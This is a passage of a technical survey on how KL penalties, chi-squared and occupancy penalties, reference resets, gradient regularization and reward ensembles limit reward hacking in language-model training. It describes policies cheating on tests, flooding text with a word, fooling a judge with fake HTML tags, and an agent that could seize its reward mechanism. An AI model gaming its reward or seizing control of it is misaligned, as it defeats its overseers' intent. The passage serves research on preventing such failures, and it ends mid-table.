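Kwa and colleagues state that if V and X are independent and light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, the true reward of the optimal policy grows without limit as β approaches zero. Their proof appears to assume its conclusion in the last step, but the formula for π* gives a short proof if both tails fall faster than any exponential. The optimal policy multiplies the probability of each response by exp((V + X)/β), which is exp(V/β) times exp(X/β). Because V and X are independent, the second factor leaves the distribution of V unchanged, so at any β the policy improves the true reward as much as it would with a perfect proxy.

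If V and X are both normal with a standard deviation of 1, half of each gain in proxy reward is real, as in the earlier case of independent noise. Raising the proxy reward by 20 takes 100 nats of KL divergence, compared with almost none in the heavy-tailed example.

Independence is a strong assumption, and a proxy that is only right on average is not enough. Suppose V follows a standard normal distribution, and the error averages zero at every value of V, but has a standard deviation of 2 when V is between −1 and 1 and is exactly zero elsewhere. The highest proxy rewards then come almost entirely from the noisy middle range, so strong optimization can't push the average true reward much above 1. This example is adapted from one by Kwa and colleagues, who suspect that some dependence also explains why Gao and colleagues saw the gold score fall. Selecting for large errors may also select for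 features that people dislike.

### Do real reward models have heavy tails?

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model based on Pythia and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and also used Starling to score 16,000 short texts written by Llama 2 7B-chat. Pythia's scores on random tokens and Starling's scores on the Llama texts appeared roughly normally distributed. The distribution of Starling's scores on random tokens was ambiguous, but random tokens are a poor substitute for text from a real reference policy.

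Random samples give little information about the far end of a distribution, so the researchers also searched for token sequences that Starling would score highly. The best one scored only 2.24, and Llama would produce it with a probability of about e⁻¹³⁴⁰. A policy that used it 1% of the time would be 13 nats from Llama and would gain less than 0.03 in average reward. With the same 13 nats, a policy could instead return only responses from about the top 1 in 600,000. The evidence for light-tailed errors is indirect, because the search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences and the scores measure U, not the error X.

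To see the failure in training, researchers added a heavy-tailed error by hand. They trained a policy with 1 billion parameters and treated a reward model's score as the true reward. The proxy reward was that score plus a bonus that depended on how many times the word "the" appeared. The training program adjusted β to hold the KL divergence near a target of 0.5. Midway through training, the model wrote reasonable text that used "the" more than usual. Later it filled its responses with the word, and the proxy reward passed a billion. Clipping the rewards would have prevented this, and many training programs do so.

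Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled test in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy against a small reward model, the proxy, and used a stronger reward model for the gold score. To make the tails heavier without changing which response ranked higher, they raised the size of each proxy reward to the 6th, 8th or 10th power and kept its sign. At the 8th power, a reward of 3 becomes 6,561, while 0.5 shrinks to 0.004. With a KL penalty at β = 1, the gold score rose and then collapsed as the policy moved away from the reference policy, while the proxy reward generally kept rising. The same pattern appeared when they added heavy-tailed noise instead.

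Like Kwa and colleagues, they did not consider the original reward models heavy-tailed on ordinary prompts. But they also tested a policy trained to attack a reward model with meaningless token sequences that receive abnormally high scores, so the large rewards came from flaws in the reward model. Under a KL penalty, the upper tail of the rewards became heavier than a normal distribution's, and the gold score rose and then fell. This suggests that measurements on ordinary text can miss heavier tails that appear only once a policy starts exploiting the reward model. However, the setup was deliberately adversarial, and a tail can be heavier than a normal distribution's and still be light by the definition above.

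Best-of-n is less exposed to the extreme form of the problem because it can make a response at most n times more likely, whereas the policy in the last row of the table makes its extreme responses 10 million times more likely. Zhang and colleagues prove that for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards, the gain from best-of-n grows only as a power of log n. Best-of-n can still overoptimize, however. In simulations by Kwa and colleagues, the true reward kept rising with n when errors were normal, but it peaked and then declined with most heavy-tailed errors.

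### What a bounded reward prevents

Rewards with fixed upper and lower limits cannot have heavy tails, which rules out large gains at vanishing KL. For rewards between 0 and 1, Pinsker's inequality limits the gain in average reward to √(KL/2), which is less than 0.01 at the 0.00015 nats in the table. A unit test that awards 0 or 1 therefore cannot produce catastrophic Goodhart in this sense.

The limit has to apply to each response's reward. Kwa and colleagues point out that limiting only the average reward makes the problem worse. Extreme responses can still bring the average close to its ceiling with almost no KL divergence from the reference policy. Raising the average further then adds so little to the objective that the best policies stay close to the reference and hardly improve the true reward.

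Clipping can also create a new error when very large outcomes matter. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading system, which would receive the same reward for a large loss and a ruinous one if both fell below the clipping limit. A bounded reward also does not prevent hacks that require a moderate number of nats of KL divergence, such as the cheating in the earlier coding example.

### When the reference policy is only an imitation

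Bounding the reward also doesn't fix problems that can arise from the reference policy. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) study these in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, assuming a reward between 0 and 1 throughout. A language model's reference policy comes largely from training on human text. Designers may trust the people who wrote that text to avoid certain bad outcomes, but the KL penalty only measures distance from an imitation of those people.

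KL divergence doesn't obey the triangle inequality, so two small steps can add up to a large one. Ordinary distances do obey it. If one town is 1 kilometre from a second, which is 1 kilometre from a third, the first and third are at most 2 kilometres apart.

Suppose trusted people never take a certain action, but the imitator can't rule it out and gives it a probability of 1 in 1,000. The people's KL divergence from the imitator is only 0.001 nats, so the imitation looks excellent. A policy that takes the action 1% of the time is 0.014 nats from the imitator, but its KL divergence from the people is infinite because it sometimes does something they never do.

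Training an imitator makes KL(people‖imitator) small, which penalizes the imitator heavily for missing things that people do but only slightly for adding things that they don't. In an unfamiliar situation, the imitator should be uncertain about what people would do, so it has to give some probability to actions they would reject.

### How the proof works

Cohen and colleagues study an idealized imitator that uses Solomonoff induction, which predicts by considering every program that could have produced the data so far. A program n bits long starts with a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so simpler explanations count for more. The weights then shift toward the programs that predicted the data best. The proof applies when an event E happens for the first time in the imitator's history.

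1. Take any program that predicts what the trusted people will do. Write a second program that behaves identically until E happens and then switches to a policy with nearly the highest possible reward.
2. The second program is longer by some number of bits, Δ. These bits describe E, the reward function and the target level of reward, and include a fixed amount of code to search for a policy that reaches the target.
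3. Each extra bit halves a program's starting weight, so the second program starts with at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the first.
4. Before E happens, both programs make exactly the same predictions. No amount of data from that period can favour one over the other, so the ratio of their weights stays the same.
5. The same construction works for every program the imitator considers. When E happens, the imitator must therefore give a total weight of at least 2^(−Δ) to the idea that people will now start maximizing the reward.
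6. A policy that really does so has a KL divergence from the imitator of at most Δ·log 2, or 0.69 nats per bit. (The published bound is slightly looser.)

If the extra code took 100 bits, for example, the policy would need at most about 69 nats of KL divergence. That total would cover the agent's whole remaining life, whether it took a thousand more actions or a billion, because the switch adds to the divergence only once. The bound also doesn't depend on how cautious the people were. If the surest way to get the maximum reward is to seize control of the mechanism that awards it, a capable agent could do so within this bound.

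More training data helps very little. It can only use up simple events, leaving ones that take more bits to describe. But some simple event always lies ahead, such as the trillionth action, which takes few bits to specify even though the number is large. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. An agent could copy the imitator exactly until such an event, with no KL divergence, and then use the whole KL budget.

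Replacing KL divergence with total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of outcomes, would be worse. Under a limit on total variation distance, only the actions that maximize the reward become more likely, even if the reference policy perfectly copies the trusted people. A finite KL budget at least rules out actions that have zero probability under the reference policy.

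### The silent teacher

No real computer can run Solomonoff induction, so Cohen and colleagues tested parts of the argument on Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model. Mixtral wrote the student's lines in a conversation, and the policy being trained wrote the teacher's. A small classifier scored how positive each student reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and the teacher received that score as its reward. Mixtral was also the reference policy. Each conversation ended at 256 tokens.

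A constant KL penalty per token was hard to tune. If it was low, the policy found a strategy with enough reward to outweigh the penalty, and if it was high, the policy never learned much. The researchers instead built a network that could not exceed a total KL budget for the conversation, and gradually raised the budget to 10 or 20 nats.

The teachers learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and received a reward of 0.5, and short turns left room for many more replies. With a KL budget of 20 nats, the policy also switched from double to single line spacing, which made room for still more turns. With 10 nats, it could not guarantee silence, but it used almost all of its budget to make silence more likely.

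The researchers then used GPT-3.5-turbo to compare pairs of conversations. It rated the unoptimized base model better than the 10-nat teachers in 84.7% of comparisons and better than the 20-nat teachers in 88.7%. It also rated the 10-nat teachers better than the 20-nat ones in 82.3% of comparisons, so the larger budget reduced quality more.

Most of the KL divergence came from the first few replies. Once the conversation contained several silent turns, Mixtral itself gave a high probability to more silence, so the teacher could stay silent while adding almost no KL divergence. The total is therefore a better guide to the teacher's behavior than the average per token. When the researchers doubled the length to 512 tokens without changing the total budget, the per-token average halved, which a developer watching only that figure would have taken to mean that the policies had moved closer to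 the reference. But the 10-nat teachers were silent about as often as before, and the 20-nat teachers were silent more often.

The results also suggest that the imitator was far from real people. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teaching conversations, the rate that corresponds to 10 nats, has a teacher who keeps answering a student's remarks with silence. If they are right, the 10-nat teachers were much further from human behaviour than from Mixtral. But this is a guess, because they didn't measure the training data.

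The experiment supports the claim that reinforcement learning can amplify a simple behaviour that the reference policy rarely shows. It does not test whether high-reward policies are usually simple, because silence would have been simple under any reward. The researchers did only seven training runs, all on one base model, and discarded one run because the policy had learned too little. The theorem, like the one on heavy tails, proves that a bad policy fits within the budget but not that ordinary training would find it. The paper's claim that all leading language models use KL regularization is out of date, now that many developers have dropped the penalty.

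### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious reference policy, based on earlier work on imitation. It keeps a set of plausible models of the trusted people and gives each action the lowest probability that any of those models gives it. Suppose three models are still plausible:

| Action | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Cautious imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
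| B | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.599 | 0.4 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0.001 | 0 |

An ordinary imitator would average the models and leave some probability on C, which an optimizer could amplify. The cautious imitator gives C a probability of zero, so no policy with a finite KL divergence from it can choose C. Its probabilities add up to 0.8, and with the remaining probability of 0.2 it asks a person what to do.

As long as the set includes an accurate model of the people, the imitator never gives an action more probability than they would. A policy's KL divergence from the imitator is then at least as large as its divergence from the people, so a policy kept within 10 nats of the imitator is also within 10 nats of the people. The designer can admit less likely models to the set to make the chance of ever losing the accurate one as small as desired, but this creates more disagreement and more requests for help.

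Requests become rarer over time because the sum of the cubes of their probabilities is finite, but there can still be many of them. For example, if the probability of asking at step t were t^(−0.4), which satisfies this condition, the imitator would ask about 6,600 times in its first million steps.

Nobody can yet build this imitator, because it would have to weigh every program that might describe the people and find the lowest probability that any plausible one assigns. A group of neural networks could stand in for the set of models, but the guarantee would fail if they all missed the same possibility. Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend this approximation where a catastrophe is possible without a strong argument that the group covers every relevant possibility.

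The method may also rule out useful behaviour. In a forum thread on the paper, *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, a commenter objected that the plan works only until someone wants an AI to do what people can't. The commenter argued that rewards can extend further than imitation because a person can recognize a won chess game or a cure for malaria without understanding every step that led to it. The paper accepts part of this criticism and aims for performance somewhat better than human without being catastrophic. Another commenter suggested applying the KL penalty to a summary of the text as well as to its tokens, because a conversation with a small token-by-token penalty might still look very strange in summary. The commenter had not tested this idea.

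*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) applies the same caution to an agent's beliefs about the world. It describes an agent that plans for the worst case among its plausible models and sometimes hands control to a mentor. Cohen and Hutter prove that, with high probability, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will never cause a kind of event that has not happened before, even if its designers did not think to forbid it. This agent is also impractical to compute.

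*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) instead lets the agent believe that it could receive a large negative reward, −L, although real rewards lie between 0 and 1. An agent that already earns 0.9 per step can gain at most 0.1 from a new scheme. If L is 1,000, a 1 in 10,000 chance that the scheme leads to −L cancels that gain, so the agent has good reason to keep doing what has worked.

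## Penalties that measure distance differently or move the reference

Researchers have tried changing how steeply the KL penalty rises, what it compares and whether its reference policy stays fixed. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that KL was still the most popular choice as of 2026, and that other penalties have often disappeared by the next model in the same line of research.

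### A penalty that grows with the ratio

The chi-squared divergence is the average probability ratio minus one:

χ²(π‖π_ref) = E[π(y)/π_ref(y)] − 1

The average is over responses that the policy produces, and the result is zero when the two policies are identical. If training subtracts β times this quantity from the reward, the optimal policy satisfies

π*(y)/π_ref(y) = (r(y) − c)/(2β)

for every response with a reward above c, a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Responses that score below c get a probability of exactly zero, whereas a KL penalty would leave them a little.

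The resistance to making a response more likely is now proportional to the ratio itself rather than its logarithm. At β = 0.1, one extra unit of reward adds 5 to the ratio, so a response that would have kept its original probability becomes 6 times as likely. Under a KL penalty with the same coefficient, the extra unit multiplies the ratio by about 22,000.

This makes a large difference in the earlier coding example, where the model can pass its tests only by cheating and the reference policy cheats once in 1,000 tries. With a chi-squared penalty at β = 0.02, the best policy cheats in 2.6% of tries, whereas under KL it cheats practically every time. If the reference policy cheated once in a million tries, the best policy would cheat only 26 times in a million. Unfortunately, the penalty limits rare honest solutions in the same way, so one that the reference policy finds once in 1,000 tries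 would also rise to only 2.6%.

A chi-squared penalty also removes most of the weakness that KL has with heavy-tailed rewards. The policies in the earlier table gained about 20 units of reward at KL divergences as low as 0.00015 nats, but their chi-squared divergences are all about 100. If the reward has a finite standard deviation σ under the reference policy, a policy can raise its average reward by at most σ√χ². In the table's example σ is infinite, so a policy that spread its extra probability over the whole tail could still gain without limit at a small chi-squared divergence.

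### Where a policy ends up

A chatbot's response can count as a single action, but many tasks take many steps, and each action changes the situation that the policy faces next. Comparing the policies action by action can then miss a large difference in outcomes. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, proposed penalizing the distance between occupancy measures instead. A policy's occupancy measure is

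μ(s, a) = (1 − γ)·E[Σ γᵗ·1(sₜ = s and aₜ = a)]

The sum runs over time steps t, and the indicator 1(…) equals 1 when the policy is in state s and takes action a. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later steps less weight. The result is a probability distribution over pairs of states and actions.

One of their examples is a simulator of patients with type 1 diabetes, where a policy monitors blood glucose and gives insulin. The true reward reflects the patient's health, while the proxy prioritizes the cost of insulin. A policy trained on the proxy can give slightly less insulin at each step, so its action probabilities stay close to the reference policy's. But the small reductions add up, and the patient's glucose moves far outside the healthy range. An action penalty averaged over steps stays small, even though the two policies' occupancy measures hardly overlap. Laidlaw and colleagues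 also prove that, in general, almost no penalty on action probabilities can guarantee an improvement in the true reward.

Occupancy measures are harder to compare than action probabilities because no formula gives them directly. The researchers' algorithm, Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization (ORPO), trains a discriminator, a second network that learns to distinguish the policy's states and actions from the reference policy's. A perfect discriminator would output log(μ/μ_ref), which is enough to calculate the penalty. Training alternates between the discriminator and the policy.

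When a penalty relies on a discriminator, the policy can get around it by moving to new states before the discriminator has learned to recognize them. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* found that ORPO's discriminator received too few updates, and that the trained policies still visited states that the reference policy never did. Training the discriminator for longer greatly reduced those visits.

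### A guarantee based on correlation

Laidlaw and colleagues assume that the proxy and true rewards have a correlation of r > 0 over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. They may disagree completely elsewhere. With σ for each reward's standard deviation under the reference policy, the bound is

(true gain)/σ_true ≥ (1/r)·[(proxy gain)/σ_proxy − √((1 − r²)·χ²)]

Here χ² is the divergence between the occupancy measures, and both gains are relative to the reference policy. After rescaling to a standard deviation of 1, the proxy equals r times the true reward plus √(1 − r²) times an error that is uncorrelated with the true reward under the reference policy. Changing the policy can raise the average error by at most √χ². Subtracting the effect of this worst case from the proxy gain leaves the part that must come from the true reward.

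The coding example in which the reference policy solves a problem honestly 10% of the time and cheats 0.1% of the time shows how the bound works. The correlation between passing the tests and solving the problem is about 0.994. Two policies that always pass have the same proxy reward:

| Policy | KL (nats) | χ² | Guaranteed true gain | Actual true gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes in the reference policy's proportions | 2.3 | 8.9 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
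| Always cheats | 6.9 | 999 | −0.10 | −0.10 |

The KL divergence of the cheating policy is 3 times that of the mostly honest one, while its chi-squared (χ²) divergence is over 100 times as large. The bound gives no guarantee for a policy that does something the reference policy never does, because χ² is then infinite.

ORPO subtracts λ√χ² from the proxy reward, with λ = σ_proxy·√(1 − r²), as the bound suggests. Taking the square root makes the force much less like a spring. When the coding model can pass only by cheating, each percentage point of cheating above the reference policy's rate adds the same penalty. The best policy therefore cheats no more than the reference policy if λ is above about 0.032, and cheats every time if λ is lower. The plain chi-squared penalty would instead let cheating increase gradually as the coefficient fell. The bound doesn't cover this example, because a proxy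 that rewards only cheating has no positive correlation with the true reward.

### What the experiments found

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalties on five tasks, including a traffic simulation in which the policy controls a few autonomous cars. The proxy there is average speed, which the cars can raise by blocking on-ramps so that highway traffic flows freely. In the pandemic task, the proxy leaves out the political downsides of restrictions. In the gridworld, a simple simulation on a grid of squares, a robot can earn proxy reward for watering tomatoes by standing where they all appear watered. The language-model task uses a small reward model as the proxy and a larger one as the true reward.

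The table shows the true reward, where higher is better. Each figure for a trained policy is the median of five runs, using the best coefficient for each penalty.

| Task | Reference | No penalty | Action KL | Action χ² | Occupancy KL | Occupancy χ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glucose control (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
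| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Tomato gridworld | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.24 | 6.86 | 9.17 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | same as action KL | same as action χ² |

In glucose control, nearly all the benefit came from measuring occupancy. Action penalties prevented the disaster but did no better than the reference policy, while both occupancy penalties came close to the −43.4 achieved by training on the true reward. The choice between KL and chi-squared hardly mattered there, though it made a large difference in the gridworld. The pandemic results were modest compared with the −2.65 achieved by training on the true reward.

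The evidence for replacing KL in ordinary chatbot training is weak. A response is a single action in that setting, so occupancy and action penalties are identical. Chi-squared beat KL by only 0.13, less than the standard deviation of 0.27 across the KL runs. Both did far better than no penalty. Laidlaw and colleagues expect occupancy to matter more for language models that hold long conversations or use tools, as many now do, but they did not test such models.

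Choosing the best coefficient also required the true reward, and *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* points out that this is impossible when designers don't know that reward. The occupancy and chi-squared penalties seemed to work over a wider range of coefficients, so a designer who had to guess would be more likely to pick one that works.

The same paper improves the bound by training against the worst true reward that would still have correlation r with the proxy. Writing G for (proxy gain)/σ_proxy, its guarantee is

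(true gain)/σ_true ≥ r·G − √(1 − r²)·√(χ² − G²)

Subtracting G² removes the penalty for movement that only follows the proxy in the reference policy's own proportions. In the coding example, the guarantee for the mostly honest policy rises from 0.81 to its full gain of 0.89, while the cheating policy's stays at about −0.10. The designer still has to choose r, and the researchers say there is no principled way to do so yet. They tried several values and kept the one that gave the best worst-case return. The chosen r ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose control.

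### When no penalty strength works

Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, asked whether an occupancy penalty could in principle select the right behaviour. They trained three policies in each of four gridworlds: a frozen policy, which stopped learning after training in a version without the hack; a hacking policy, trained on the proxy reward; and an intended policy, trained on the true reward. They then calculated whether any value of λ would rank the intended policy above the other two, with the frozen policy as the reference.

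There may be no penalty weight λ that favors the intended policy over both the frozen policy and a hacking policy. Suppose the frozen policy earns 10 units of proxy reward, the intended policy earns 12 at a distance of 4 from it, and the hacking policy earns 30 at a distance of 8. The intended policy scores higher than the frozen one only if λ is below 2/4 = 0.5, because the penalty must not outweigh the 2 extra units of reward. It scores higher than the hacking policy only if λ is above 18/4 = 4.5. No λ meets both conditions, so a weak penalty selects the hacking policy and a strong one selects the frozen policy.

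The table shows the percentage of ten runs in which a suitable λ existed. The researchers turned each trained network into a policy in two ways. "Soft" policies are more likely to choose actions with higher estimated values, while "near-greedy" policies choose the action with the highest estimated value, except for a 5% chance of taking a random one.

| Policies and penalty | Box Moving | Absent Supervisor | Tomato Watering | Rocks and Diamonds |
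|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft, √χ² | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Soft, KL | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Near-greedy, √χ² | 60% | 40% | 30% | 0% |
| Near-greedy, KL | 40% | 50% | 0% | 0% |

In Rocks and Diamonds, no run had a suitable value. The policy can flip a switch that raises the observed reward for a rock from −1 to +10, while the reward for a diamond is only 1, so the hack's advantage is very large.

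These results are consistent with ORPO's success in a similar tomato gridworld. Laidlaw and colleagues trained policies and checked whether they improved on the reference. Opryshko and colleagues compared three finished policies, but training could produce a fourth that is better than the frozen one and worse than the intended one. Still, their test shows that even a penalty that measures distance perfectly can force a choice between blocking a high-reward hack and allowing the full improvement.

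Their own method needs no reference policy. Before learning from a new experience, the agent predicts how it would behave with and without that experience, and discards the experience if learning from it would lower the return the agent currently expects. This method performed about as well as training on the true reward, but it needs initial data without reward hacking and took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long in the simulated robot tasks.

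### Distance inside the reward model

Another option is to measure distance in the reward model's internal representation of a response. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, trained a reward model called InfoRM to compress each response into a list of numbers that keeps what predicts human preference and discards the rest. They then calculated the mean m and covariance matrix Σ of these lists for the starting model's responses. For a new response with representation s, the penalty is proportional to the Mahalanobis distance,

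D = √((s − m)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − m))

The Mahalanobis distance, D, measures how far a response's representation is from the mean in standard deviations, allowing for correlations between the representation's components. A response 2 units from the mean has a distance of 4 in a direction where the standard deviation is 0.5, but only 1 where the standard deviation is 2. The penalty grows in proportion to D, so it pulls equally hard at every distance. Its advantage over a KL penalty is that the model can rephrase an answer freely if the representation stays the same.

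In four language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, responses that GPT-4 identified as reward hacking usually lay far from the starting model's responses. The new penalty also beat the KL penalty when both were used with the InfoRM reward model. On helpfulness questions, GPT-4 preferred responses from the model trained with the new penalty in 51–62% of comparisons and those from the KL-trained model in 13–17%, with the rest ties. The margin was much smaller on harmlessness questions, at 30–33% against 24–28%.

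The method depends heavily on the representation. Miao and colleagues found that outliers in an ordinary reward model did not reliably correspond to hacking, so developers could not just add the penalty to an existing reward model. Even with InfoRM, the reward and the penalty come from the same network, so a hack that the network represents as a normal, high-quality response would get a high reward and almost no penalty.

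### A reference that moves

With reference resets, the training program periodically replaces the reference policy with a copy of the current policy. Researchers proposed this for reasoning models to stop the KL term from growing large enough to dominate the reward. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues found that resets can also improve the true reward, in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

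In theory, resets just weaken the penalty. If training reaches the optimum before each reset, the policy after k periods is

π_k(y) ∝ π₁(y)·exp(k·r(y)/β)

where π₁ is the original reference policy. This is the same policy that a single run would reach with a coefficient of β/k. In the example where the model can only cheat, a β of 0.145 holds cheating to about half of all tries in the first period. After one reset, the next period would take it to 99.9%.

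A moving reference doesn't restore the starting behaviour. Between resets, it pulls the policy back toward a recent version of itself, but each reset moves the reference along with the policy, so the total distance from the starting policy has no limit. The penalty acts more like drag, which slows movement without reversing it. If the policy has begun to hack the reward by the time of a reset, the penalty will then make the hack harder to unlearn.

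The experiments nevertheless favoured resets. The researchers trained models to summarize Reddit posts, using an 8-billion-parameter gold model as the true reward, and reset the reference every 200 steps. The table gives how often the gold model preferred the trained model's summary to a reference summary:

| Model | Before reinforcement learning | Fixed KL reference | Resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
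| Pythia 2.8B | 25.6% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 16.4% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 28.1% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

A weaker penalty did not explain the improvement. For Pythia 1B, no fixed β matched the resets, and neither did lowering β to β/k in each period k, which should lead to the same optimal policy. Resets at β = 0.3 and a fixed reference at β = 0.06 gave similar proxy rewards by step 1,200, as the theory predicts, but the gold reward was clearly higher with resets. Policies with similar proxy rewards can apparently differ a lot in quality, depending on how they were trained.

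### Sharp peaks and gradient regularization

Ackermann and colleagues attribute the difference to the shape of the reward around the trained policy. They argue that a proxy is less trustworthy where its reward has a sharp peak, where a small change to the response makes the reward drop steeply. People should value two nearly identical answers about equally. If the proxy scores one of them 2 points higher, it predicts that people would choose that answer 88% of the time, when the real figure should be near 50%, so at least one of the scores must be wrong. A policy on a sharp peak produces many such pairs, so the proxy's predictions about the policy's outputs must be poor.

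They formalize this with two assumptions. Suppose the true reward of two responses that are close together never differs by more than a, and the policy produces close pairs whose proxy rewards differ by more than K, with K > a, at a rate P. The reward model's average prediction loss must then exceed the lowest possible loss by at least

2·(σ(K) − σ(a))²·P

where σ(x) is the predicted probability that people prefer a response scoring x points higher than another. With K = 2 and a = 0.1, each such pair adds at least 0.25 nats of loss. Linking sharp peaks in the reward to the model's parameters takes a further proof, which covers policies with continuous actions and normally distributed noise. Language models choose among discrete tokens, so for them the argument is only a motivation.

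Measurements during one of the runs with resets fit the explanation. After each reset, the gradient of the reward, which measures how steeply the reward changes with the model's parameters, rose sharply and then fell once the proxy reward had levelled off. Sharpness and the reward model's prediction loss fell with it. Resets also changed win rates by less than 2 percentage points for DPO, which trains directly on preferences without a reward model, as expected if resets work by avoiding false peaks in a reward model.

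Gradient regularization aims for flat regions directly. It maximizes

J(π) − κ·‖∇J(π)‖²

where J is the average proxy reward, ∇J is its gradient and κ sets the strength of the penalty. The program calculates the gradient, moves the parameters slightly along it, calculates it again, and uses the difference to estimate how to make the slope gentler. This raised the time for a policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds in one set-up, where generating the responses took 7.4 seconds, so the extra cost was small. The penalty has no reference policy and does not measure distance at all. A policy can move as far as it likes over gentle slopes.

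In the tests on general instructions, a small OpenAI model, GPT-4.1 Nano, provided the preferences for training the reward model and also judged the results. With a 3-billion-parameter policy, the win rates against a set of reference answers were 44.2% without a penalty, 52.8% with KL, 49.2% with resets and 59.2% with gradient regularization. The researchers stopped each run early based on its win rate on the training prompts, so these figures show what each penalty added to early stopping. They repeated the whole process three times for the 1.5-billion-parameter policy. Gradient regularization beat KL each time, but resets did slightly better with the most accurate reward model.

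They also trained models on grade-school mathematics. One version used an exact rule to check the answer. In the other, a 1.5-billion-parameter model judged correctness after seeing the right answer. Both versions added some reward for formatting. The table gives accuracy on test questions:

| Reward | Policy size | Before training | No penalty | KL | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
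| Exact rule | 0.5B | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Exact rule | 1.5B | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Model judge | 0.5B | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Model judge | 1.5B | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

The last row is the clearest case of hacking. Without a penalty, the larger policy became far worse than before training. In the judged runs, models learned to fool the judge with extra brackets and invented HTML tags. The KL penalty prevented most of the damage, and gradient regularization did better. With the exact rule, the models had much less to exploit, and the KL penalty lowered the smaller model's accuracy by 8 points. The researchers did not tune β for these mathematics runs, so a weaker KL penalty might have lowered accuracy less. They didn't tune κ either, but they tried two learning rates for gradient regularization.

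Ackermann and colleagues warn that a proxy could also have flat peaks where it is wrong. Gradient regularization might then lead the policy toward reward hacking, and a low gradient would be falsely reassuring. They did not observe this and knew of no proxy with such peaks, but the coding loopholes described earlier may be an example. A loophole that works on every problem still earns the full reward when the model changes the rest of its program, so the peak around it could be broad and flat.

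### Restricting the direction of movement

An outside test of gradient regularization was much less favourable. Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with a loophole in the prompt, then measured the true reward on problems without it. Gradient regularization only slowed the decline in true reward. After one pass through the training problems, the true reward was 0.39, compared with 0.19 for ordinary training. After two passes, both had fallen to zero. One conference listing gives the title of the gradient regularization paper as *Gradient Regularization Prevents Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, but this result better supports the "mitigates" in its other title.

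Deng and colleagues propose controlling the direction in which the parameters move. They first train the model briefly on clean examples and find the few directions that account for most of the change in each weight matrix. During reinforcement learning, they keep only the part of each update that lies along those directions. Unlike a restoring force, this constraint completely blocks movement in other directions and puts no limit on how far the parameters can move along the chosen ones.

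The idea came from comparing an honest training run with one that learned to hack. Between steps 20 and 80, the main direction of change stayed fairly constant in the honest run, with an average similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means an identical direction. In the hacking run, the similarity was roughly 0.2 lower, and in some layers it fell below 0.1.

With 1, 5 or 10 trusted directions, the true reward after two passes was between 0.51 and 0.53, close to the best of any method. But the protection may not last. With 5 or 10 directions, the model began hacking at about step 200. The batch size implies that two passes took roughly 190 steps, so the scores for those runs probably come from just before the hacking began. With one direction, the proxy reward had still not reached the hacking level after 400 steps. The researchers call the work preliminary and say that using so few directions can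 limit what the model learns.

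## Reward ensembles that subtract their own uncertainty

A KL penalty grows as a policy moves away from its reference model, whether or not the proxy reward is still accurate there. A reward ensemble is meant to detect where the proxy is unreliable. Developers train several reward models and treat their disagreement about an output as a sign that the scores are partly guesswork. Subtracting that disagreement from the reward favours outputs that the models score consistently. If the models disagree more as the policy's outputs become less like their training data, the subtraction acts as a restoring force.

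### Three ways to combine the scores

A typical ensemble has three to five reward models that start from the same pretrained language model and learn from the same comparisons. They differ only in their random seeds, which set the order of the training examples and the starting values of the layer that produces the score. The models score ordinary outputs similarly, but the comparisons provide little information about very unusual outputs, so the models may score those differently.

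Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways to combine the scores r₁, …, r_k of k models:

- the mean: m = (r₁ + … + r_k)/k
- the minimum: the lowest of the k scores
- the mean minus a variance penalty: m − λ·(1/k)·Σ(rᵢ − m)²

The coefficient λ sets how much disagreement costs. The table applies the rules to three outputs, with five models and λ = 0.5.

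| Output | Scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
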